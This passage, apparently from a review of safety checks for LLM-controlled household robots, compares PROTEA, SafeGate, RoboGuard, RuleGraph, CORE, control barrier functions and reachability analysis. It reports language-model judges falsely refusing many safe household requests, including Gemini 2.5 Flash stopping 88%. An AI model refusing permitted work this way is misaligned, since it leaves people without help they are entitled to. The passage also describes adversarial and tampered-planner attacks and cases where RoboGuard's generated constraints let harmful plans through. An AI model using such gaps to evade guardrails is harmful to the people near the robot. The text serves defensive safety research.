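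HarmPlan's premise is realistic because, as Popular Science notes in its report on PROTEA, a planner obtained from a third party may have been tampered with. Such a planner may produce a harmful plan from a harmless request, and a classifier that reads only the request can't detect this.

The table compares PROTEA with judging the whole plan and the unfiltered scene together in a single step. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

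| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, judging plans step by step hardly changed recall but increased false alarms. The models flagged a robot for approaching a bin before it had thrown anything away, and for turning on a second light. Three other models had done poorly when judging the whole plan. Llama 3.3 70B had caught 78.7% of the harmful plans, Mixtral 8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. All three caught substantially more with PROTEA, even in the hard cases.

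All the models were worst at recognising the loss of important items, such as keys, wallets and phones. This is a concern for the medicine box, because throwing something away is dangerous only if someone needs it. Tracking the state step by step helped most in this category. None of these judges belongs to the newest generation, and a current model might well do better, but Cui and colleagues' results suggest that overcaution persists.

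### SafeGate, a hybrid of language model and fixed rules

A hybrid check uses a language model to interpret the situation and a conventional program to make the decision. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, SafeGate, in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. One of the paper's examples, "Bring the hot coffee to my daughter," helps explain SafeGate's six stages.

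In stage 1, a language model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a statement of what the robot can do. It checks for hazards in the command, then in the scene, then in relation to the user. At each level it considers four categories adapted from safety standards: physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and harm that results from an action the robot completes successfully. The last category would cover the missing walking frame. The model also has to list any missing information, which here includes the daughter's age.

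Stage 2 matches each hazard with a template from a library written by people. A template contains the conditions that would prevent that hazard. In stage 3, a fixed program goes through the following rules in order and applies the first that fits:

1. If a severe hazard can't be prevented, reject the command. An example is throwing a knife at someone.
2. If it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, ask the user.
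3. If a hazard has no template, hold the command until someone adds one.
4. If critical information is missing, ask the user.
5. If the model is uncertain about a hazard of critical severity, ask the user.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

If the daughter's age is critical, SafeGate asks for it. Suppose the answer is 15 and SafeGate authorises the command. Stage 4 then combines the conditions from the matching templates into a task safety contract, which has three parts. Invariants must hold in every state, such as "the cup is upright". Guards must hold before a particular action, such as "the daughter is sitting down" before the handover. Abort conditions stop the robot at once, for instance if a toddler comes close to the cup. (These conditions are illustrations rather than quotations from SafeGate's library.)

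The planner's prompt includes the contract. In stage 5, a program steps through the plan symbolically, tracking where the robot, objects and people are, and checks that each step satisfies the contract. If the plan fails, the planner gets a limited number of attempts to repair it before SafeGate rejects the command. Stage 6 checks for contract violations again while the robot is working. After a violation, the robot halts and SafeGate rejects all further actions.

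Stage 6 runs its checks before and after each action, so if someone steps into the robot's path during an action, the next check may come too late.

There is also a weakness at the start, because the fixed rules in stage 3 act only on hazards and unknowns that the language model has reported. If the model doesn't report the toddler, the program authorises the command. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) found a similar dependence in two other hybrids, RoboGuard and SafePlan. RoboGuard compiles written rules into temporal logic, and in the paper's tests every harmful plan that got past it traced back to a mistake the language model had made in writing the formal rules. SafePlan has several checkpoints, but they all compare the robot's actions with a specification that nobody has checked for safety.

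### Misses, false refusals and what a household will put up with

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages of SafeGate on 230 commands for manipulation, navigation and assistance. The results for clearly safe and clearly unsafe commands can be shown in a confusion matrix, a table that compares a check's decisions with the correct answers. "Stopped" includes commands that SafeGate paused to ask a question.

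| | Authorised | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe commands | 0 (misses) | 100 |
| 83 safe commands | 77 | 6 (false refusals) |

The researchers gave the same commands to four other systems. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each command in a single prompt and could accept it, reject it, or ask for clarification. SELP and RoboGuard, which check commands against formal constraints, could only accept or reject.

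| System | Unsafe commands accepted (of 100) | Safe commands stopped (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 (7%) |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 40 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 73 (88%) |
| SELP | 26 | 12 (14%) |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 (25%) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash caught every unsafe command in the test, but it also blocked most of the harmless ones. If a family made 30 harmless requests a day like those in the test, Gemini would block about 26 of them, GPT-4o about 14 and SafeGate about two. Even two blocked requests a day might lead some people to look for a way to turn the check off.

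SafeGate's alarms would also be less trustworthy at home than in the benchmark, which has a much higher proportion of unsafe commands. In the benchmark, 100 of the 106 commands that SafeGate stopped were unsafe, a precision of 94%. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, SafeGate would stop that one and about 72 of the 999 safe ones, so its precision would be a little over 1%. After dozens of false alarms, the user may well approve the dangerous request too. PROTEA's precision would also be lower in most homes, where harmful plans are much less common than in HarmPlan.

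SafeGate's result is still impressive, but there are reasons for caution. Even if the commands are a fair sample of what people ask, zero misses in 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. Obi and colleagues wrote the initial hazard templates and supplied the benchmark, which may have helped SafeGate. In a further test with 30 simulated hazardous scenarios, SafeGate stopped every command while RoboGuard authorised 28, but the test couldn't measure false refusals because it included no safe scenarios.

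The confusion matrix also leaves out ambiguous commands, where the right response is to ask, such as "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" when the robot doesn't know what is in the bottle. The published percentages imply 46 such commands, which leaves one of the 230 tasks unaccounted for. SafeGate asked about only 13 of them, or 28%, while GPT-4o asked about 91%. Obi and colleagues say that SafeGate could resolve some of the others by structured reasoning, but concede that this part needs further work. SafeGate's low rate of false refusals may partly come from asking too rarely.

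*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* reports that its method refused none of 40 safe instructions. This is encouraging, but 40 instructions are too few to rule out a false refusal rate of around 7%, which is the rate for SafeGate.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of check shows the same trade-off and how long each check takes. They used GPT-4o as the planner, with 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones that they had modified to get past safeguards. The last column gives the share of unsafe instructions that led to the harmful outcome in the simulator.

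| Check | Time per safe task | Safe instructions refused | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules on each action) | 0.00 s | 3.4% | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (classifier, request text) | under 1 s | 2.7% | 20.1% |
| EMBGuard (classifier, plan text) | under 1 s | 31.1% | 19.6% |
| RoboSafe (rules generated by a language model) | 22.8 s | 91.0% | 5.8% |

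RoboSafe prevented far more harm than the other systems, but the robot completed only 11.3% of the safe tasks with it, compared with 64.8% without any check. The slower systems spend most of their time running language models. RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds per task, and MADRA, in which several models debate the request, took 9.7. A delay that long is only annoying when the robot is fetching a cup, but it could matter in an emergency.

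Wang and colleagues also rank the checks by the average of five measures, which puts Llama Guard 3 Vision with the request text first and RoboSafe last. This average gives a percentage point of false refusals the same weight as one of harmful outcomes, which seems wrong for most households. People would probably accept more refusals from a robot that carries hot pans than from one that folds towels.

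## RoboGuard: turning written safety rules into constraints on a plan

RoboGuard, one of the hybrid checks compared above, uses a language model to write constraints for the robot's current surroundings and a conventional program to test the plan against them. Its designers report a large drop in harmful plans, but other teams have since found higher failure rates. In most of the failures those teams explain, constraints were wrong or missing, and the program correctly enforced the ones it had.

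### Safety Chip and temporal logic

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system that used the same kind of program but got its constraints from people. A person states each constraint in English, such as "never pick up phone". GPT-4 translates it into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert checks the translation, which is easier than writing the formula from scratch.

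LTL is a notation for statements about the order of events. It starts from simple facts that are true or false at each step, such as whether the robot is in the hallway, and joins them with "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and a few operators for time. G means "at every step" and F means "at some later step". "A W B" means that A stays true until B becomes true, or for good if B never does. Here are three of Yang and colleagues' constraints in this notation:

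| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never pick up the phone | G ¬grabbed(phone) |
| Turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book | ¬grabbed(book) W switched_on(coffee machine) |
| After being in the hallway, go to the statue at some point | G (at(hallway) → F at(statue)) |

A program converts the formulas into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The program moves through the automaton as the planner proposes actions. If the next action would make it impossible to satisfy the constraints, the Safety Chip blocks it, and a language model tells the planner which constraint the action would break. Finishing the task also counts as an action. In one example, the planner tried to stop after delivering a book, but the Safety Chip blocked this because the robot had been in the hallway and had not yet visited the statue.

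Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks in simulated homes, with one to five constraints at a time. One set of constraints concerned only the order in which the robot entered rooms, while the other also involved objects.

| System | Obeyed constraints, rooms | Completed task, rooms | Obeyed constraints, objects | Completed task, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the constraints | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
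| Constraints in the planner's prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked translations | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety Chip, translations checked by experts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

They also ran two tasks on a real four-legged robot with up to ten constraints. The planner that had the constraints only in its prompt obeyed them in 34% of runs, and in none of the runs with more than five constraints. With the Safety Chip, the robot always obeyed them. These figures measure how often the robot obeyed its constraints, many of which (such as visiting the statue) have nothing to do with danger. The robot test also assumed that the checked formulas were right and that nothing mechanical failed.

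The main difficulty is that each constraint names a particular object or place, so someone has to think of it in advance. "Never take the hot pan into the hall" protects a child playing in the hall, but not if she wanders into the kitchen. Which constraint follows from a general rule, such as "keep hot things away from people", depends on what is in each room. In a family home that can change several times an hour, so it is impractical to have a logic expert write new constraints each time.

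### How RoboGuard derives and enforces a constraint

RoboGuard uses a language model to turn written safety rules into constraints on a robot's plan. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* explains that an operator configures RoboGuard in advance with general safety rules and a description of the robot. RoboGuard then works in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model separate from the planner receives the rules, a description of the robot and the current world model, which is a graph of regions and objects. It reasons step by step about how the rules apply in that setting and outputs constraints in LTL. It never receives the user's request, so someone whose prompt makes the planner produce a harmful plan has no direct way to remove a constraint. The designers call it the "root-of-trust" model because all later steps rely on its output.

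The second stage uses no language model. A program builds an automaton from the constraints and runs the plan through it. If the plan breaks a constraint, the program looks for a new plan that satisfies every constraint and keeps as much as possible of what the user wanted.

The paper illustrates the method with a map of two regions, and a household version might go as follows. The robot is in the kitchen with a hot pan, and a child is in the hall. The written rule is "keep hot things away from people". A suitable constraint would be

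G (pick(pan) → (¬goto(hall) W place(pan))).

In words, once the robot has picked up the pan, it must not go to the hall until it has put the pan down. Suppose someone wants the pan on the hall table, and the planner outputs `pick(pan)`, `goto(hall)`, `place(pan)`. The automaton for this constraint needs only three states:

| Action | State of the automaton afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | Not carrying the pan |
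| `pick(pan)` | Carrying the pan |
| `goto(hall)` | Violation, so the program rejects the plan |

All this happens before the robot moves. RoboGuard would accept a plan to visit the hall first, then come back and move the pan to the counter, because the robot isn't carrying the pan when it goes to the hall. If the child comes into the kitchen, the same rule should lead to a different constraint, perhaps G ¬pick(pan), which the language model has to write from the updated world model.

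The designers prove a theorem about the second stage. Write φ for the generated constraints and π for the plan that RoboGuard outputs. Then

π satisfies φ,

whatever the planner proposed and whatever the user typed. This is a stronger statement than anyone can make about a language model acting as a judge. But it doesn't yet mean the plan is safe. For that, a further condition has to hold:

every plan that satisfies φ is safe.

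The theorem doesn't prove that this condition holds, and in practice that depends on the language model in the first stage. The Safety Chip has an expert at this stage, and without the expert the planner broke constraints in 6 to 16% of the simulated runs. Those runs used GPT-4 in 2023 to translate single sentences that someone had already written. RoboGuard's task is harder because its model must also identify which constraints apply in the room.

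### Results on the designers' own tests

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* reports tests with GPT-4o as the planner. The designers chose seven harmful behaviours, worded each in ten ways and tried each wording in three environments, for 210 trials per condition. The table shows how often the robot carried out a harmful plan.

| Type of request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
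| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial prompt | 92.3% | 2.3% |

The robot still completed all the safe tasks in the test. The planner alone already refused nearly all harmful requests that were stated plainly, so almost all of RoboGuard's benefit is in protecting against people who try to manipulate the robot. The 0.2% figure is a little odd, because it amounts to less than half a trial out of 210. It must come from further averaging that the paper doesn't explain.

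The 210 trials are also less varied than they appear, because the model that writes the constraints never receives the request. Rewording a request can change the plan but not the constraints, so the trials tested that model on only three environments. If it writes a good constraint for one of them, the constraint will probably stop all ten wordings of the same behaviour.

When attackers adapted their prompts to the guardrail, between 2.5% and 5.2% of attempts succeeded. The small rise fits the design, because knowing a constraint exists doesn't help an attacker remove it.

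In a separate test, 4.3% of harmful plans got through with step-by-step reasoning and 12.8% without it. The figure rose to 25.7% when the model worked without reasoning and also sampled more randomly, picking less likely words more often. (These percentages fit 3, 9 and 18 failures out of 70.) The automaton was the same throughout, so the differences come from the quality of the constraints. If an operator switched off the reasoning to save time, the theorem would still hold, but much of the protection would be lost.

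In a further test on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful prompts. With a sample that small, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

RoboGuard's token use is modest, at 8 to 21% of the attackers' according to the paper's table, or 12 to 21% according to its text. This comparison somewhat understates the burden, since attacks are rare and a household would run the guardrail every day. Delay probably matters more to most owners. RoboGuard took several seconds per task in Wang and colleagues' comparison, while Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, timed the automaton check alone at about half a millisecond. Nearly all the delay must therefore come from the language model. Since that model's output doesn't depend on the user's request, the robot could in principle run it whenever the world model changes and have the constraints ready before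 anyone speaks.

### When the constraint is wrong

In October 2026, a team with a competing method, RuleGraph, published a test of RoboGuard on 70 adversarial requests built from RoboGuard's benchmark. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* reports that four of the requests (5.7%) led to harmful plans. This rose to seven when the attacker could inspect the constraints and the reasoning behind them. Seven requests also led to harmful plans under the ordinary attack when the team replaced GPT-4o with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, so a newer model didn't automatically help, although this one is small and cheap.

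These results are worse than the designers' but don't clearly contradict them. Four failures in 70 are consistent with a true failure rate of about 2% to 14%.

Some of the formulas generated in the team's tests were close to the opposite of what safety required. One instruction involved leaving an oven on with its door open. RoboGuard's language model wrote G ¬switchoff(oven), which forbids turning the oven off. The program enforced this constraint and accepted the plan. The theorem still held, because the plan obeyed the generated constraint.

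In another case, the robot was instructed to move a carbon monoxide detector from its outlet to a closet shelf. The generated constraints forbade switching the detector off but allowed the robot to remove it, which has the same effect. They also required the robot to put the detector on that shelf. It isn't clear how the model could have specified the shelf, since it never receives the instruction. The match may be a coincidence, or the rerun may have given the model more information than the original design allows.

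RoboGuard did worse on longer instructions. The team wrote 97 of them, most of which combined harmless chores with one harmful step. In those cases, the robot should do the chores and skip the harmful step. RoboGuard's second stage is meant to keep as much of a plan as the constraints allow, but it handled only 16 of the 97 instructions correctly. Nine ended in harm. In the other 72, the robot either refused the whole instruction or produced an incomplete or wrong plan.

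RuleGraph deals with such instructions by splitting them up. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model turns six general principles, such as keeping exits clear, into rules about the objects in the world model.
2. It divides the instruction into parts, judges each one in the context of the whole, and sets a goal that includes only the legitimate parts.
3. For each relevant rule, it writes a separate plan towards that goal and revises the plan until a judge finds no violation.
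4. It merges the plans in pairs, checking again after each merge, until one plan satisfies all the rules.

For example, if someone asks the robot to tidy the living room and balance an open bottle on the running television, RuleGraph leaves out the bottle and keeps the tidying. It allowed no harmful plans on either set of instructions and handled 81 of the 97 long ones correctly. When the team replaced the separate plans with a single plan that had to satisfy every rule at once, the system allowed two harmful plans and the number handled correctly fell to 65.

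In exchange, RuleGraph gives up RoboGuard's theorem that the final plan obeys the rules, because its judge is a language model. Several of its components also receive the user's words, which gives a manipulative user more ways to influence it than RoboGuard does, although the team's own adaptive attacks failed. RuleGraph also makes many more model calls. RoboGuard generates its constraints in one call, while RuleGraph may revise each planning step up to seven times.

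### When no constraint covers the hazard

A constraint can also be missing altogether. RoboGuard failed most of Obi and colleagues' simulated scenarios, which they divided into three groups of ten. It authorised eight of the ten tasks in which harmless elements become dangerous in combination, all ten in which the robot lacked a critical piece of information, and all ten in which the action was harmless but left a danger behind.

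The walking frame belongs in the last group. A constraint would stop the robot from moving the frame only if the language model had worked out that the owner needs it to stand up. Obi and colleagues blame rules written in advance for these failures. An operator could add a rule about mobility aids, so the result depends partly on which rules were tested. But no added rule would let RoboGuard request the information missing in the second group.

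Das and colleagues found that RoboGuard can also accept an unsafe plan when its constraints are correct. They connected the unmodified RoboGuard to a planner called SPINE and tested 14 cases on four maps, each with a construction area that the robot had to avoid. RoboGuard's language model wrote the right constraint for every map. But in two cases, SPINE's plan was only to go to a laboratory, or to go there and map it, and the only route ran through the construction area. RoboGuard accepted these plans because the construction area didn't appear in them.

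The household robot could make the same mistake. With the child in the hall, the plan `pick(pan)`, `goto(living_room)` satisfies the constraint about the hall, even if the robot can only reach the living room through the hall.

Das and colleagues fix this by replacing each `goto` with the sequence of regions on the route before running the check. In 28 cases they constructed to test this, the check exposed all 12 hidden hazards and gave the right verdict on the other 16. The navigation software then has to take the route that the program checked. If it can choose among several routes, the program has to check them all.

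RoboGuard's results on the other 12 cases were less worrying. It rejected both plans that named the construction area and accepted five safe ones. The remaining five produced errors instead of verdicts, because SPINE and RoboGuard used different formats for the `inspect` action. Such mismatches are easy to fix once someone notices them, but a robot needs a rule for what to do when its safety check crashes.

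### When the world model is wrong or too coarse

RoboGuard's language model gets its information about the surroundings only from the world model, which the planner also uses. If the child is missing from the world model, the language model has no basis for a constraint about the hall, however well it reasons.

The world model may also become outdated between the time the language model writes the constraints and the time the robot moves. *RoboSafe* (2025) addresses this by repeating its safety check before every action. A vision-language model examines the current scene and recent actions, then generates safety conditions as short pieces of code. The system runs the code and, if a condition fails, blocks the action or asks for a new plan. However, RoboSafe produced many false refusals in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which shows that repeated checks aren't necessarily accurate.

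Some hazards depend on how the robot moves, but RoboGuard's constraints treat an action such as `goto(hall)` as a single event. They can forbid the action or restrict its order, but they can't limit how fast the robot takes a corner with a full pan or specify how much room it leaves around a person. *EvoPlan* (2026) first verifies the list of actions, then expands them into possible movements and checks those using signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL but can describe quantities over time. For example, a condition could require the pan to stay at least a metre from the child during the whole movement. If a movement fails, the system keeps the part of the plan it has already verified and replans from there.

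The team behind RoboGuard has taken another route. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, present a successor called CORE, which needs no map or ready-made world model. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and names safe and unsafe areas, for example `ON(floor)` as safe and `AROUND(wet_floor_sign)` as unsafe. Other software finds these areas in the image and projects them onto a grid of the floor. For each cell of the grid,

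estimated probability that the cell is safe = safe readings ÷ (safe readings + unsafe readings).

If a cell has 8 safe readings and 2 unsafe ones, the estimate is 0.8, so CORE would treat the cell as unsafe at a threshold of 0.9. A controller then changes the robot's movement only as much as needed to keep it out of the unsafe cells.

Ravichandran and colleagues report that CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that don't reason about context, and that it performed almost as well as a version with perfect information about the scene. CORE acts on the movement itself, so it can account for the route even when a vague command such as `goto(living_room)` doesn't specify one.

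However, CORE covers fewer kinds of hazard than RoboGuard. Its rules describe where the robot may be, so they cannot forbid putting the medicine in the bin. Its guarantee is also probabilistic, and depends on the camera and the model detecting a dangerous area before the robot enters it. If a child runs out from behind a door, they may not detect the danger in time.

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) recommends several layers of guardrails, and RoboGuard and CORE could be two of them. RoboGuard could keep the pan out of the hall, and CORE could steer the robot around the child if she came into the kitchen. Both would still rely on a language model or vision-language model to recognise that a hot pan is dangerous to her.

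## Limiting motion, speed and force

Most of the checks described so far finish before the robot moves, but a person can step into its path a second later. Motion limits work during the movement, comparing the requested motion with the latest sensor readings many times a second and slowing or redirecting the robot if necessary. Some are ordinary programs on the robot's main computer. Others run on separate, certified hardware that can stop the motors even if the main computer has crashed.

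### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) is a formula for the robot's safety margin, h. The margin is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a robot that has to stay at least 0.5 m from people,

h = distance to the person − 0.5 m.

It isn't enough to forbid negative margins, because the robot could then drive at full speed until h reached zero and have no room left to stop. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, review earlier methods that went to the other extreme and never allowed the margin to shrink. Under such a rule, a robot that had backed away to 3 m could never come closer again. The modern condition lies in between:

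rate of change of h ≥ −α × h.

The number α sets how fast the robot may use up its margin. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 2 m may shrink at up to 2 m/s, but a margin of 0.1 m at only 0.1 m/s. Ames and colleagues also allow a curve in place of the straight line α × h, as long as it rises with h and passes through the origin.

If the requested motion meets the condition, the software passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it finds the velocity that meets the condition and minimises

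(corrected velocity − requested velocity)².

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that a robot's computer can solve many times a second. On a straight line it reduces to simple arithmetic. If the robot drives towards a person at speed v and the person walks towards the robot at speed w, the margin shrinks at v + w, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α × h − w.

The table applies this with α = 1 per second to a planner that requests 1.0 m/s.

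| Situation | Margin h | Limit on v | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing still, 3.0 m away | 2.5 m | 2.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s, as requested |
| Person standing still, 0.8 m away | 0.3 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| Person 0.8 m away, approaching at 0.5 m/s | 0.3 m | −0.2 m/s | Retreat at 0.2 m/s |

If the person in the second row stays still and the planner keeps requesting 1.0 m/s, the robot slows as it gets closer. It is 0.61 m away after one second and 0.54 m after two, and it never reaches 0.5 m. In an open room, the smallest correction may be a turn, so the robot can keep much of its speed and pass the person at a safe distance.

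This is a clear improvement on Zhang and colleagues' rule, which checks the clearance only once before each `Move` command.

Ames and colleagues prove that a robot that always meets the condition never leaves the safe region. If noise or a modelling error pushes it out, the condition drives it back. For example, at 0.4 m from a person the margin is −0.1 m, and the robot has to retreat at 0.1 m/s or more.

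The proof holds only if the robot can always carry out a motion that meets the condition. In the third row of the table, for example, the robot can't retreat if its back is to a wall. The arithmetic also depends on the robot being able to change speed instantly, which is roughly true of a light arm moving slowly but not of a heavy base on wheels.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) deals with this problem on a Segway, which has to tilt backwards before it can brake. The software predicts what would happen over the next second if a backup controller took over immediately, and allows only movements that leave the backup controller able to keep the Segway safe.

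### When the measured distance is wrong

The condition uses the distance the sensors report. Suppose the person is 0.8 m away but the camera software estimates 1.2 m. The software then calculates a margin of 0.7 m and allows 0.7 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s. If the error stays the same, the robot keeps approaching until the estimated distance is close to 0.5 m and the true distance is close to 0.1 m.

Cosner and colleagues showed this by driving the Segway at 1 m/s towards a line it was not supposed to cross. In simulation, they gave the controller a position 0.4 m behind the true one. The estimated position stayed on the safe side, but the simulated Segway crossed the line after 3 seconds. The same thing happened after 6.7 seconds with a real Segway that estimated its position using a camera.

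Their remedy is to add the largest expected error to the calculation. In the one-dimensional example, this gives

v ≤ α × (h − largest expected error) − w.

With an allowance of 0.4 m, the estimated distance of 1.2 m gives a speed limit of 0.3 m/s, which is correct for the true distance. The real Segway stayed behind the line with this correction, and its computer repeated the calculation 250 times a second.

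But the robot has to make the same allowance when its estimate is accurate. If it correctly measures 0.8 m, it now retreats at 0.1 m/s and settles 0.9 m from everyone, which is too far to hand someone a cup comfortably.

The largest error is also hard to know in advance when a neural network estimates the distance. An allowance measured in a bright laboratory may be too small for a dark hallway with a mirror. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) calls perception error the central challenge for this kind of control. It notes that the robust method assumes errors stay within a fixed bound, and proposes a method that adapts to measurements unlike those in the training data. No allowance helps if the software fails to detect the child, because the calculation then doesn't include the distance to her.

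### Reachability analysis

A control barrier function (CBF) calculates how fast the safety margin is shrinking now. Reachability analysis calculates every position the robot could end up in over the next several steps, allowing for the imperfect response of its motors and wheels.

Suppose a robot plans to drive forward at 0.5 m/s for three seconds, and each second adds an error of up to 5 cm. It could be 0.45 to 0.55 m ahead after one second, 0.90 to 1.10 m after two, and 1.35 to 1.65 m after three. If it would hit a cupboard beyond 1.60 m, the plan is unsafe, even though the robot would most likely stop at 1.50 m. Slowing to 0.4 m/s in the last second changes the final range to 1.25–1.55 m, which is safe.

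Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, applied this to robots on which GPT-4o chose the driving and turning speeds directly. They first recorded 600 steps of each robot's motion in an empty space, because they wanted to estimate its errors from data rather than from an engineer's model. The system then repeats a cycle:

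1. GPT-4o receives the robot's position, the distance to the goal and the laser readings, and outputs speeds for the next three to five steps.
2. If an obstacle is near, a program computes the region the robot could reach at each step, deliberately making the regions slightly too large.
3. If a region overlaps an obstacle, the program adjusts the speeds little by little until none does.
4. If it can't find safe speeds in time, the robot uses the previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

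The guarantee depends on the last step. The robot starts from a standstill, which is safe, and from then on it always has either a new safe plan or the rest of an old one to follow.

Hafez and colleagues tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot, among blocks and in a furnished house, and on a real JetRacer, a small car. They report no collisions but don't say how many runs they made. The method let the TurtleBot3 come within 0.1 m of obstacles. A simpler filter that looked only one step ahead needed a distance of 0.5 m and still allowed some collisions when GPT-4o controlled the robot.

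This safeguard could work even if GPT-4o was bad at stopping the robot. The prompt told GPT-4o to request at least 0.1 m/s, because otherwise it tended to output zero and the robot didn't move.

The safety calculation took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and planned steps. OpenAI's usage limits restricted GPT-4o to at most about 1.5 plans per second. At its top speed of 0.5 m/s, the TurtleBot3 travels a third of a metre between plans.

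The guarantee rests on some strong assumptions:

- Obstacles don't move.
- The robot detects all of them instantly.
- It can brake to a standstill within a known number of steps, and then stay there.
- The recorded data are enough to bound its errors.

In the JetRacer test, ten motion-capture cameras around the laboratory tracked the car's position precisely, which few homes could offer.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet in a kitchen. A person walking at 1.6 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 4.8 m after three seconds. A robot that had to avoid that whole area would hardly ever move. Hafez and colleagues point to related methods that handle moving people and vehicles. A more practical goal would be for the robot to stop before anyone could reach it, although a person could still walk into it.

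### Motion limits that take account of what the robot is holding

A robot may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but shouldn't do the same with a full cup of water. An ordinary collision limit treats the two movements alike. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write extra limits based on what the objects are, and a control barrier function (CBF) to enforce them.

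Their system first builds a 3D map of the scene from about 50 to 200 pictures and labels the objects in it. It then asks GPT-4o a series of short questions about the object in the gripper and each object in the scene. The answers lead to three kinds of limit:

- **Position.** The water must not be above the laptop. The software extends the laptop's shape upwards until it reaches beyond the arm's workspace, and treats the result as a forbidden region.
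- **Caution.** The arm must approach certain objects more slowly. In effect, the software lowers α. With α = 0.5 instead of 1 in the earlier example, the robot would approach the person at 0.15 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s.
- **Rotation.** The cup must stay upright.

GPT-4o answers these questions before the movement starts. During the movement, the CBF corrects the arm's motion 45 times a second without waiting for a language model. This division is sensible because the meaning of "laptop" stays the same during a movement while the arm's position changes.

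Brunke and colleagues tested the system with a person steering a real arm by remote control. They ran each method 40 times, five times for each combination of scene and object. The table covers four of the eight combinations and shows the average share of the time in which the arm broke at least one limit.

| Object in the gripper | Nearby objects | No limits | Collision limits only | With limits from GPT-4o |
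|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | Books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Laptop, books | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Knife | Balloons, paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The extra limits didn't slow people down. Users working by remote control moved a bottle 132 times an hour with the system and 120 times without it. In a real kitchen, the system also corrected movements generated by neural networks, such as one that would have put a metal cup in a microwave.

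The zeros show that the arm obeyed the limits GPT-4o had written, not that those limits were right. To check the limits themselves, Brunke and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with a list of more than 50 correct limits. GPT-4o found 99% of them, but only 60% of the limits it proposed were on the list. The other 40% were unnecessary and could leave the arm little room to work in a crowded kitchen. The researchers also adjusted the prompt until GPT-4o did well enough on their test data, so its accuracy on new objects may be lower.

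The rotation limit is less strict than the others. The software penalises tilting but doesn't forbid it, because a strict rule could leave the arm with no permitted movement. The penalty reduced the arm's typical rotation speed by about 75%, which probably prevents many spills but doesn't guarantee that the cup stays upright.

The objects in these tests also moved only when the robot moved them. Keeping the hot pan away from the child would require a forbidden region that moves with her, as Kim and colleagues propose, and the robot would have to keep detecting her while it carried the pan. Brunke and colleagues leave changing scenes to future work. *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs* (2026) pursues a similar idea for robots with only one camera.

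### Safety functions on separate hardware

All these methods run as software, often on the same computer and with the same cameras as the rest of the robot. A crash or a failed camera could disable both the planner and its safeguards. Manufacturers therefore put a few simple functions on a separate safety controller, which has its own sensors and connection to the motors' power supply or brakes. The controller usually has two circuits that monitor each other, and it stops the robot if they disagree.

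The best known of these functions is the emergency stop. Pressing the red button cuts the motors' power, either at once or after the robot has braked. It works whatever the planner has output, but only after someone has noticed the danger and reached the button. If this takes two seconds, a robot driving at 0.5 m/s travels a metre in that time, so it also needs functions that act automatically.

Power and force limiting allows for occasional contact between the robot and people, and keeps that contact gentle. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016, gives maximum forces for different parts of the body. When a robot presses steadily, the limits include 65 newtons on the face and 140 on the hand. The gripper on the wheeled humanoid described earlier closes with more than 90 newtons, a force between those two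 limits. The specification also limits pressure, because the same force does more damage through a sharp edge.

In a collision, the force depends mainly on speed, mass and how much the body gives way. If the body acts like a spring,

peak force = speed × √(effective mass × stiffness).

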